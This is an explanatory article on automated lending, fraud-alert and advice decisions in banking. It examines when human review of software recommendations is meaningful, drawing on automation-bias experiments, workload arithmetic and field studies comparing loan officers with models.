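# Automated financial decisions with little human involvement: ethical and legal risks

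## What do software and staff each do when a financial firm decides about a customer?

Automated decision-making in finance is the use of software to make decisions that loan officers, investigators, advisers and claims handlers once made themselves: whether to lend and at what price, whether a payment looks criminal, which investment suits a saver, and whether to pay an insurance claim. In most of these cases, the software produces a recommendation, such as a score, approval, refusal, alert or price, which an employee may accept or change. Firms cite this employee as a safeguard against the software's mistakes.

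The ethical and legal risks arise where human review is weak. A customer can lose a mortgage or a bank account because of an error that nobody examined, and the firm may then struggle to explain the decision or say who is responsible for it. Human review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different result. It is nominal when someone formally approves the decision but could rarely change the outcome, or rarely does. The difference has consequences under European and British law. An outsider has to follow a case through the firm to tell which kind of review took place, because a signature doesn't show it.

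### One loan application, from data to letter

A couple might ask a German bank for a mortgage while one of them is on parental leave. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a case study by the German research institute HIIG, describes the route their application would take, based on interviews with people in the lending business.

A front-desk employee takes the application, helps the couple fill it in and records their income and existing debts. A credit bureau, an outside company that collects repayment histories (Schufa is a German example), supplies a credit score. The employee can already change the result at this stage. If the employee enters only the reduced income of the leave months, every later step uses a figure that will be out of date within the year.

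The bank then feeds the bureau's score into its own model, which calculates the risk that the couple will default. Nobody handles the individual file at this stage. The system compares the model's output with a threshold to decide whether to refuse the application, approve it, or send it to a person. German banks often use two thresholds to create a traffic-light system, with green for approval, red for refusal, and yellow for the unclear cases in between. Somebody at the bank set those thresholds long before the couple applied. Moving the refusal threshold by a few points would change the result for more applicants than any one employee will ever meet, and the person who moves it doesn't see any of those applicants.

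A yellow application goes to a risk analyst, who reads the file and makes the final decision. For a green or red application, the front-desk employee can see the score but has no authority to depart from it. However, staff can sometimes process an application manually instead. René Stephan, a bank adviser, told the researchers about parents on leave to whom he would never have expected to be able to offer a mortgage, until a caseworker told him, "Just process it manually." The parents had a chance because he asked and a colleague had the power to say yes. The same rules would have led to a refusal if he had simply accepted the signal.

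Other lenders require a loan officer to sign off on the system's recommendation in every case before the letter goes out. Formally, every applicant then gets a human decision, but how meaningful that decision is depends on what the officer can see besides the score, how many files are waiting, and whether the officer may override the recommendation.

A refused applicant can still complain after receiving the letter, and a member of staff can reopen the file. But it is hard to complain effectively without knowing what went wrong, and HIIG found that applicants often have little idea why the bank decided as it did.

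A credit-risk expert in the same study insisted that "at the end of the day, it's humans who make the decision." That is accurate for yellow applications, but for red ones it is accurate only in the sense that humans chose the threshold. The researchers also found that neither individuals nor institutions had a complete overview of the process, and that some employees did not know whether their system ran on fixed rules or on AI. German credit assessment mostly uses fixed if-then rules, and adaptive models are still uncommon. Employees who don't know how a step works will find it harder to notice when it has gone wrong.

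### A suspicious-transaction alert

Monitoring for financial crime begins with a payment, usually a routine one. Software compares each transaction with a set of rules or with the customer's normal pattern, and raises an alert when the result passes a threshold. An analyst opens the alert and either closes it as harmless or passes it to an investigator, who looks at the account as a whole. The firm then decides whether to send the authorities a report, called a suspicious activity report in the United States.

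The analyst, the investigator and whoever approves the report can each change the outcome of an alert, but they never see a payment that didn't raise one. Only the people who write the rules and set the thresholds can influence what happens to those payments. The traffic light system sends staff the cases in the middle of the range, while transaction monitoring sends them only the cases at the top, so no one reviews the rest.

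### Four ways to divide the work

These cases contain four different arrangements, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

When a person decides with advice from software, nothing happens until that person acts. The risk analyst with a yellow file has a score among other evidence and must form a view before the bank can answer. When a person approves each case, the case also waits, but it already has a finished answer attached, and accepting that answer takes the least effort. When a person watches and can stop the system, decisions take effect unless that person steps in. This is usually called "human on the loop", while "human in the loop" means that someone must act in every case. When nobody looks, the recommendation becomes the decision, as it does for a red application whose adviser never picks up the phone.

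In June 2024, Michael Hsu, then acting head of the agency that supervises US national banks, described a similar progression. He argued that AI in banking was following the same course as electronic trading, which first gave people inputs to their decisions, then worked beside them as a co-pilot, and finally acted as an agent on their behalf. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024), he warned that the harm from weak controls increases "steeply" with each stage, and advised banks to have controls and clear accountability in place before moving to the next.

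His stages describe how a technology changes over time, but a single loan product can combine several arrangements at once, and the thresholds determine which one applies to each applicant. A bank that narrows its yellow band sends fewer cases to its analysts without dismissing anyone or rewriting any policy. An arrangement can also change without anyone deciding to change it. If reviewers who must approve each case start accepting whatever the system sends them, the result is close to having no human review. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output or its lack of an alert over other available evidence, makes this more likely.

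### Errors and overrides

Whether a reviewer helps depends on what mistakes there are to catch. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for a loan, and someone can know afterwards which of them would have repaid.

| System's recommendation | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 70 | 80 (false positives) | 150 |
| Approve | 30 (false negatives) | 820 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

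A false positive is a harmless case that the system wrongly flags, here a reliable borrower whom it would refuse. A false negative is a harmful case that it wrongly passes. The system in the table is right about 890 people in 1,000, but because defaulters are rare, more than half of the people it would refuse would have repaid. A stricter threshold would catch some of the 30 defaulters it would approve, but would raise the number of wrongful refusals above 80. A looser threshold would reduce wrongful refusals but miss more defaulters.

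Suppose a loan officer then reviews the 150 recommended refusals and overrides 20 of them, and that 15 of those 20 applicants would repay and 5 would default. Of 20 files picked at random, about 11 applicants would repay and about 9 would default, so the officer chose better than chance. An officer who overrides no refusals doesn't change the result, even if they sign every file. But a high override rate is weak evidence of careful review, because a careless officer can override just as many refusals.

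In practice, the bank sees only some of these outcomes. It learns about its false negatives when loans go bad, but it rarely learns about its false positives, because an applicant it has turned away gets no chance to repay. Mistakes that harm customers are therefore harder for the firm to notice, and a reviewer who reads the refusals is one of the few people who could find them.

### How common each arrangement is

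The published surveys count firms or software systems. Neither is a count of customers' cases, and that limits what one can conclude from them.

The older British figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers. In the survey, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning the software could make a range of decisions alone while people were meant to oversee the critical or ambiguous ones, as with the traffic light. Taken literally, that is about 13% of all uses. Only 2% of uses were fully autonomous. Only 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, and 46% said they partly understood it, largely because they had bought systems from outside suppliers. The survey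 counts each use once, whether it sorts internal emails or refuses 100,000 borrowers a year, so the share of decisions that are fully autonomous may be very different from 2%.

The two authorities published their next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. Of 196 firms, 86% reported using AI, compared with 75% two years earlier. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that both the respondents and the questions had changed, and that the results describe only the firms that took part.

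A new set of questions, answered by 105 of the firms, covered AI agents, which are software that can carry out a series of steps towards a goal. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that agents supported human decisions at 80% of these firms and carried out actions within preset rules at 46%. At 22%, agents had to obtain human approval for certain actions, and at 2% they had broad autonomy, with limited human involvement while they acted. The shares overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent. No more than 9% of firms expected to let agents approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting their plans for the coming year.

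Firms outside the 2% may also make decisions without a person reviewing the case. 46% of firms had agents that act within preset rules, and these may well act without anyone approving the case. Much of the software that turns borrowers down is not an agent at all. A bank with a rule-based traffic light system could truthfully report that it has no autonomous agents while refusing every red application without anyone reading it.

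Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that surveyed firms commonly required human approval and review before a system went live, but that monitoring afterwards was much less common. According to DIGIT, around half of firms used ongoing monitoring and around half used periodic review. This gap is a problem for any firm that relies on a person watching the system as its safeguard. Firms also relied on deep technical understanding less often for systems they had bought (24% of firms) than for systems they had built themselves (77%), although bought systems made up 53% of those that firms rated highly material.

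The evidence from outside Britain is less precise. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 58% of industry respondents use AI for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling, but these figures include pilots. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, in which 76% of banks expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. The software company SAS and Microsoft were behind the survey with FT Longitude, and both sell products in this area, so the forecast calls for some caution. Their commercial interest is less likely to explain another finding, that 42% of the banks had no defined "kill switch" for a model that crosses its preset boundaries, which limits what staff can achieve by monitoring it.

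Some firms doubt that a person can stay involved in every case. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants at its meetings in late 2025 said AI agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. Their concern is reasonable, because nobody can usefully approve each of the hundreds of small steps an agent may take in one task. However, their proposal would shift people from approving cases to monitoring a system, and the firms have a financial interest in it because they would save the reviewers' wages.

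### The European Banking Authority's warning

In May 2026, while large banks were announcing job cuts, a European regulator said in an interview that people should check the results when a bank uses AI for credit assessments. She was Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes EU banking rules. The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* reports that she wanted these checks at many points along a chain of AI processes, not only at the end. In the mortgage application, for example, a colleague at the first step could have corrected the income figure in a minute, but a loan officer who sees only a refusal and a score at the last step cannot tell that the figure came from a few months of leave.

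Her colleague Alain Otaegui asked for less human involvement in compliance work. He said banks already have the technology to fully automate identity checks on customers, but should keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop", meaning a person who watches and steps in. Merkeviciute said false positives in fraud detection were part of the worry. These remarks to a journalist are not binding, and they don't specify how many checks are enough or what the person checking must be able to change.

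Adding checkpoints requires more people with time to review cases, and the announced cuts fall largely on the middle and back offices where such people work. HSBC was considering cutting about 20,000 jobs on the assumption that AI would shrink those departments, and Standard Chartered planned to eliminate more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030. The European Banking Federation, the industry's association, replied that predictions of half the workforce disappearing were far from what was happening, and bank executives told the EBA that they needed new staff to use the tools. Nordea, which planned to cut up to 1,500 jobs, said it would maintain "appropriate human oversight in critical processes". That phrase could describe either an analyst who decides yellow cases or one employee watching a dashboard.

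## Why do staff come to accept nearly everything the system recommends?

A bank can promise human oversight in good faith and still end up with staff who accept whatever the system recommends. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that this has happened, because if a system is right 99 times in 100, a careful loan officer will agree with it about 99 times in 100. Review is nominal when the officer would have agreed just as readily with the one wrong recommendation.

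Staff come to accept nearly everything the system recommends for six reasons. They rely on the software instead of examining cases themselves, their attention fades when errors are rare, they have too little time, they see only the data the model used, they risk blame for overriding the system but not for agreeing with it, and they lose the skill to judge a case unaided. All six can occur in one department, but they need different remedies, since a training course, for example, doesn't give staff more time to review cases.

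### Automation bias

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of airline-style "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have screens and flight computers, in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. They distinguished commission errors from omission errors. A commission error means acting on the automation's wrong advice despite other evidence, as when a loan officer signs a recommended refusal even though a payslip in the file contradicts the income figure. An omission error means missing a problem because the automation didn't flag it, as when an investigator overlooks a strange payment in an account already open on the screen because it has no alert.

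The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. A reviewer who sincerely reports checking a file may therefore be mistaken.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a controlled experiment that shows how large the effect can be. In it, 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. They also had to press a button in response to each of 100 events during the session. Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong response to six others. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

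Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. When the aid's advice was wrong, students followed it on average 3.92 times out of six, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Almost a quarter followed it all six times.

Overall, though, the students with the aid did better, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it, because the aid helped them with the ordinary events. Software can likewise raise a bank's average accuracy while its staff miss problems they would once have caught.

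The students underrated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% on average when it was actually 94%. Yet they followed it when it contradicted a gauge they knew to be accurate, even though they believed the aid failed almost one time in five. Students who believed the aid made them more accurate, or who felt they could leave responsibility to it, tended to make more errors. These are correlations within a group of about 40, but they suggest that telling staff "the system can be wrong" won't do much by itself.

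### An experiment closer to office work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks by an international group of experts, concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools. It cites an experiment that resembles a back-office job, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), in which Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control where the errors were.

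Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer wrong figures than the other participants, but also fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%). Many firms ask staff to justify each override in writing. If the result holds there too, this rule will discourage some good overrides along with some bad ones.

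How often participants caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke a rule for what counted as a valid value, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Errors in a credit file are often of this last kind. For example, the reduced income of a parent on leave matches the payslip, and an officer has to think about what it means for a 25-year mortgage to see that it is the wrong figure to use.

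More than a thousand of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI at least a week earlier. The sceptics among them caught more errors and were more accurate overall. However, four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so suspicion improved scores more than it usually would. If a system is wrong in one case in 50, a suspicious reviewer has many more chances to reject something correct.

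### Professionals, and people who distrust the software too much

Experiments on students and online workers may exaggerate automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's recommendations too readily, because these participants have little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed experiments with AI that gives reasons for its output. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks, and gave them decisions in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. A few others also tested experts on their own work and found a much weaker bias.

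This is the best reason to doubt that the cockpit results apply to banks. But it rests on comparing a small number of studies that also differed in other ways, and some of those differences suggest that the bias does extend to lending. Most of the studies that found the bias asked people to make predictions, and a risk analyst has to predict whether a borrower will repay. Ziadeh and Knoche also report that people rely more on AI when a case is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. In a traffic-light system, those are the yellow cases, the only ones a risk analyst sees. An expert with 250 files to clear by the evening may also have more in common with a Mechanical Turk worker than with a doctor testing a tool on a patient's scan.

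Some people make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a system's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. Research summarised by Beck and colleagues shows that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it outperforms humans overall. *What is Human in Judgment? (2026)* compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public. Participants made an identification and then received AI advice, some of which was wrong. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to a wrong answer. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets.

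The order probably helped, because these participants had committed themselves before they saw any advice. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, people rely more on a recommendation when they see it before forming a view. A loan officer is in that position when the score appears at the top of the file.

Too much distrust of the software can harm customers as much as too much trust. An officer who dislikes it may refuse an applicant whom it correctly approved, and in the bank's records the refusal will look like independent judgement. Estimating how often loan officers and investors err in each direction requires evidence from the lending and advice experiments.

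### Attention fades when errors are rare

Automation bias can affect reviewers on their first day, but their attention fades more slowly, as they learn over several hundred correct recommendations that looking closely rarely turns anything up. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, recalls psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's old observation that automation leaves people to watch a system that usually works and step in when it fails in an unfamiliar way, which is the work they are least suited to. Naito also cites evidence that when errors are rare, people check less and miss a larger share of them.

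A more accurate system can make its reviewers worse at catching errors, and managers can miss the decline because only the errors that reviewers catch are recorded. Suppose a system makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases and the reviewers catch five. A year later the system hasn't changed, but the reviewers are less attentive and catch only two. A manager who looks only at the number of recorded errors could conclude that the software has improved and needs fewer reviewers.

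In the experiment with emissions figures, participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three screens and 48 seconds on each later one. They may have become less careful, or simply faster with practice. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong made no difference to how participants treated the rest. This is some evidence against quick habituation, but the task had only ten screens, so it can't show how an analyst's behavior changes over months of work.

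### Too little time per case

Staff accept recommendations partly because they have little time to check each one. Suppose a lender has 1,000 cases a day and four reviewers, who each work 420 minutes a day. They have about 1.7 minutes per case. The participants who checked emissions figures took 48 seconds to compare one number with one table, and still missed many errors. At that speed, a reviewer could compare two numbers per case and would have almost no time left to decide anything.

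A check that could overturn a refusal might look more like this, again with invented figures.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the recommendation and the reasons for it | 2 |
| Compare income and debts with the documents | 5 |
| Look for mistakes or outdated entries in the credit record | 3 |
| Ask the applicant or a colleague about anything that doesn't fit | 5 |
| Decide, and write down why | 3 |
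| Total | 18 |

At 18 minutes each, 1,000 cases are a day's work for 43 reviewers. The lender's four reviewers can examine 93 in a day. If the lender asks them to approve all 1,000 in that time, they cannot check most cases properly, however conscientious they are.

The bank could instead choose which cases to check in full. If the system recommends refusing 150 of the 1,000 applicants, fully checking only the refusals would take 2,700 minutes and require seven reviewers. The approvals would then go through without review, and the bank would bear the cost of the bad loans among them. Some firms set the threshold so that the system sends staff only as many cases as they can handle.

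In Naito's general version of the constraint, the number of cases multiplied by the minutes each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' total minutes. Naito presents this as a hypothesis and does not calibrate it on real institutions. By Naito's account, if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers offsets the growth for only 2.6 years. The lender that hires four more people today would have 3.4 minutes a case, but would be back to 1.7 in less than three years. The argument concerns patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit as much as they like. It applies to a lender to the extent that applying for a loan becomes quicker and cheaper.

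Patent offices also provide the best evidence from real work. American patent examiners get less time per application after certain promotions, so researchers can compare the same person's decisions before and after. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them after promotion, and that the extra patents were of below-average quality. These examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, so even reviewers with far more than 1.7 minutes become more lenient when they have less time.

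Hurried patent examiners become more lenient, not stricter, because the law presumes that an application meets the requirements. An examiner needs time to build a case against it, but none to let it pass. When software attaches a recommendation to a loan file, a bank officer also has to build a case to override it. A hurried officer will therefore tend to accept the recommendation, even when it is to refuse the loan.

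*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review (2026)* studied a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. The share of code changes on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%. Each reviewer gave more silent approvals than before but about the same number of comments, as one would expect if people had reached the limit of what they could read. A silent approval is not necessarily careless, however, because an engineer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say.

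Laboratory studies are less consistent about whether time pressure makes people rely more on the software. *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)*, a paper on AI in pathology, cites one study in which people relied on automation more when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. Even if time pressure doesn't increase reliance, nobody can read an applicant's bank statements in 100 seconds.

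### Seeing only what the model saw

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may be unable to find the error. If the screen shows the score and the data behind it, and the data are wrong, checking one against the other will only confirm the recommendation. In the mortgage example, an officer who sees the reduced income next to a refusal will find the two consistent.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, examined why people fail to catch an AI system's mistakes outside their own field. In one experiment, participants received answers from an early version of GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and could research the answers online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Having already read an answer, they may have searched for support for it.

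The researchers also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging study in which people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. That study had suggested that careful questioning of the model contributed to the success. On factual questions, though, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. A simpler strategy could explain much of the gain. People contributed knowledge the model lacked by answering for themselves when they knew the answer, and accepted the model's answer when they didn't.

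In a bank, that knowledge might come from a phone call to the applicant, a letter from an employer, or a colleague who has seen similar cases. An officer without any of these can do little more than repeat the model's calculation. But the experiment with online research suggests that access alone isn't enough, and that the officer should gather the outside facts before seeing the recommendation. Another option is to show the officer arguments for both outcomes. In an experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues found that reading arguments for both answers helped participants when the model was wrong, although it didn't improve their results overall.

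### Blame for overriding, none for agreeing

A bank notices the loans that go bad but rarely the good borrowers it refused, so an officer is more likely to be blamed for approving a bad loan than for refusing a good one. In the earlier example of 150 recommended refusals, the five overrides that ended in default appear in the bank's losses under the officer's name, while the 15 that ended in repayment look like any other good loans. If the officer had signed all 150 refusals, the record would show no mistakes.

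Even a diligent, well-meaning officer can learn to agree with the system, because each bad override leads to an awkward conversation with a manager, while no one complains about a wrongful refusal that stayed in place. Agreeing is not completely safe, since a firm in trouble may blame the employee who signed, but such scandals are rare, while loans go bad every month. Naito cites the scholar Madeleine Elish's term for such an employee, "moral crumple zone", meaning a person who is held responsible for a system they had no real control over.

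This argument rests mainly on what lenders can observe. The experiments support it indirectly, but they also suggest that simply holding people accountable may not help. Mosier and colleagues found no significant difference when they told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance. Pilots who said they felt responsible double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel responsible and to check. In the emissions experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants also made no difference, but it was only 75 pence, and the task may have been too hard for extra effort to help. Neither experiment tested the remedy this argument suggests, which is for firms to review cases where staff wrongly agreed with the system as closely as failed overrides.

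### Skills that go unused

People who only approve recommendations stop practising the judgement they would need to reject one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)*, a framework for companies that deploy AI agents, describes how repeated requests for approval make review reflexive, and how reviewers disengage and eventually lose the knowledge needed to oversee the work. It adds that this decline can continue for a long time before a failure reveals it.

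The framework asserts this loss without measuring it, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the other causes. Better evidence suggests that reviewers would become easier to sway if they did lose skill and confidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a study in which less experienced doctors were more likely to change their diagnosis when a computer disagreed with them, and another in which people followed automation more when they trusted it more than themselves. New staff may be the easiest to sway, because they joined after the software arrived and have no earlier skill to fall back on.

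A bank could measure how much skill its analysts lose by having them decide a sample of files each month without seeing the recommendation and comparing their results over time. This would also give them practice.

### What training can change

Training works better against commission errors, where people follow wrong advice, than against omission errors, where they miss events the system doesn't announce. In a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, Skitka taught one group about both errors and how to avoid them. These students followed wrong advice an average of 2.59 times out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Telling students that they must verify every recommendation had no significant effect, and neither did putting the word "Verify" next to each one. Working in pairs made no difference either,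 which suggests that requiring two signatures may not protect a firm from these errors.

The EU's AI Act expects people who oversee high-risk systems to be aware of automation bias, but awareness addresses only part of the problem. Someone also has to search the unflagged cases for what the software missed, and the firm has to give that person time to do it. Training can explain why attention fades when errors are rare, but reviewers still return to a queue in which almost every recommendation is right. Staffing changes, such as shorter shifts or a more varied set of cases, might help.

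Training cannot give reviewers more than 1.7 minutes per case; that requires more reviewers or fewer cases. Reviewers who see only the model's data need access to other sources and permission to use them. Blame is a matter for managers, who decide which mistakes to count and who is held responsible for them. Even skill comes from deciding whole cases rather than from courses, and that practice takes reviewers away from the queue.

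## Does a human reviewer make lending and advice decisions better?

A reviewer who can change a system's recommendations can repair the wrong ones, but can also spoil the right ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if the repairs outnumber the spoiled decisions:

error rate × share of errors caught > rate of correct recommendations × share wrongly overturned

Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases, and a loan officer catches 30% of its errors but wrongly overturns 2% of its correct recommendations. In 1,000 cases, the system makes 50 errors, and the officer corrects 15 of them. The officer also wrongly overturns 19 of the 950 correct recommendations, so the bank ends up with 54 errors instead of 50.

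The officer does harm because correct recommendations far outnumber errors. If the same officer works with systems of different quality, the results per 1,000 cases are as follows.

| System's error rate | Errors repaired | Correct recommendations spoiled | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 18 | 12 fewer errors |
| 5% | 15 | 19 | 4 more errors |
| 2% | 6 | about 20 | about 14 more errors |

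This officer corrects as many errors as they introduce when the system is wrong in 6.25% of cases. If the system is more accurate than that, the officer improves decisions only by catching a larger share of its errors or overturning a smaller share of its correct recommendations.

For a yes-or-no decision, the condition simplifies to more than half of the overrides being right. In this example, only 15 of 34 were. A bank can check whether an override was right only when the officer approved the applicant.

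Counting errors also treats every error as equally serious. In the earlier example, a loan officer overrode 20 refusals, and 15 of those applicants repaid while five defaulted. The officer reduced the number of errors by ten, but if each good loan earns the bank €1,000 and each default costs it €5,000, the overrides lost the bank €10,000. The officer also approved loans for 15 people whom the system had wrongly refused. Whether the officer improved the decisions depends on whether one measures accuracy, profit or fairness to applicants. Customers' trust is a fourth possible measure, and it can rise without any improvement in the other three.

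### Loan officers compared with software

The largest experiment compared people with software, and neither reviewed the other's work. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied a large American car lender that had introduced an automated system alongside its human underwriters, the employees who decide whether to lend and on what terms. The lender randomly assigned each of about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships to the system or an underwriter, which led to about 140,000 loans.

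The software's loans were 10.2% more profitable, with profitability rising from 26.4% to 29.1%. Their default rate was 6.8% lower, a drop of 1.6 percentage points. The software also charged an average of 0.44 percentage points more interest, so borrowers paid for some of the extra profit.

The researchers found two likely reasons for the gap: the underwriters' incentives and the complexity of the loans. The lender restricted high-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value, and underwriters competed with other lenders for the loans. Underwriters favoured risky borrowers just below the limit, where they could still offer an attractive rate. Among loans just below the limit, the software's default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters'. Underwriters and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters'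 results got much worse on risky and complex ones, while the software's stayed fairly stable.

Some of the loans were still running, so Jansen and colleagues had to predict how many would default. Those predictions probably don't explain the result, because the software was still 2.5 percentage points more profitable on the roughly 19,000 loans with fully observed outcomes. A more important limit is that the underwriters never saw the software's recommendations, so the experiment can't show how many of the software's errors they would have caught or how many of its good decisions they would have changed for the worse.

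Human judgement did worst on the difficult cases in this experiment, which does give lenders a reason to be careful about which cases they send to people. A traffic-light system sends analysts the unclear cases on the assumption that those need human judgement.

These results also provide little evidence about unusual times. Khoei (2026) proposes that human underwriters protect lenders when an unexpected shock makes a model's training data misleading, and uses car loans during the COVID-19 pandemic as a test case. If the hypothesis is right, a lender might reasonably keep reviewers who cost it a little profit in ordinary years.

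### Facts that the software doesn't have

People do better when they have information that the software lacks. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 firms that sell goods on credit. The firms subscribed to Credit2B, whose model scores business customers and recommends a credit limit for each. At the end of November 2018, Credit2B gave about half of the firms, chosen at random, a slider for moving the recommended limit up or down. The other firms saw a fixed limit. Credit2B told the first group to use the slider if they had information of their own about a customer. Neither group knew it was in an experiment.

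Firms with the slider began to depart from the recommendations by 18% more than the other firms did. Over the next three months, their customers' payment records and credit scores improved more than those of the other firms' customers. The improvement in credit risk came only from the most obscure customers, private firms with no public accounts or social media presence. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones on social media.

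A supplier's staff may visit a customer's premises or notice a change in its orders. What they learn helps when the model has little other information, but it seems to add little once the model can get enough from other sources.

Some firms without the slider could still depart from the recommended limit, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. It covered only a few months of one kind of credit, and a customer's later credit score is partly a prediction. The paper discloses that Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Still, random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a simple comparison of firms that do and don't give their staff discretion.

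A Chinese lender to small businesses has its officers look for such facts in every case. It relied on loan officers until 2020, then let software make all its decisions until mid-2023. It brought officers back partly because a new cap on interest rates stopped it from charging high rates to cover high risks, and partly because competition pushed it to lend to a broader range of borrowers. Its software now analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision.

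*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers at this lender approved in 2024. The software had recommended refusing 60.9% of them. The share of all the software's refusals that officers reversed is unknown, because the lender keeps no data on the applications it turned down. The loans earned an average profit of 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the lender had followed the software.

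The officers' notes suggest where some of the extra value came from. Officers added more when they had recorded, for example, that a borrower's family would help with repayment, or had found an explanation for a lawsuit or an odd movement of cash. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had grown mainly because of work on the family home, which was now finished. As with the mortgage applicant on parental leave, an accurate figure was misleading until someone asked about it. The effects were small, though. Each kind of note was associated with an increase in added value of 3.5% to 7.5% of a standard deviation, which measures how much that value varied from loan to loan.

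In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) asked 27 advisers at a large German savings bank to recommend whether customers should invest in personal loans to strangers. Each adviser judged ten loans from a set of 24, first alone and then after seeing a risk rating from an AI model. The advisers saw only the seven facts about each loan that the model had used, and they could not contact the borrowers.

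The advisers' final recommendations differed from the model's in 30% of cases and were about 3 percentage points less accurate, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These figures imply that for every 100 recommendations, the advisers corrected about 14 errors and introduced about 17. When they had only the software's data, their overrides were right about half the time. The researchers reasonably conclude that giving a banker the final say did not make the advice worse. It did not measurably improve the advice either, and an experiment with 27 advisers could easily miss a modest effect in either direction.

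A case can be difficult because it involves many known facts that interact or because important facts are missing, which may explain why underwriters did badly on complex car loans while suppliers did well with obscure customers. Software is usually better at combining known facts. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study of small-business lending by Liu, which found that loan officers use fewer pieces of information than a model and give too much weight to the most striking ones. When facts are missing, a person has an advantage only if they can find them. The car lender's underwriters worked on applications from dealerships, so they probably had little chance to learn more about a borrower with a thin credit file.

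AI writing tools may also weaken the advantage that human reviewers get from reading an applicant's own account. Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes an experiment on this in a summary of his work, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*. Lu and his colleagues had 59 professional evaluators assess 1,000 small-loan applications and varied the share written with AI. When the share was 15% to 30%, more qualified borrowers got loans and the default rate did not change. When it was 60% to 75%, the applications became so similar that the evaluators could learn little from them. The evaluators put in less effort and became more reluctant to approve loans, and the loans they did approve performed worse. The paper on the experiment is still under review, but if the result holds, an interview will be more useful to a lender than a written statement.

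### Overriding the right recommendations

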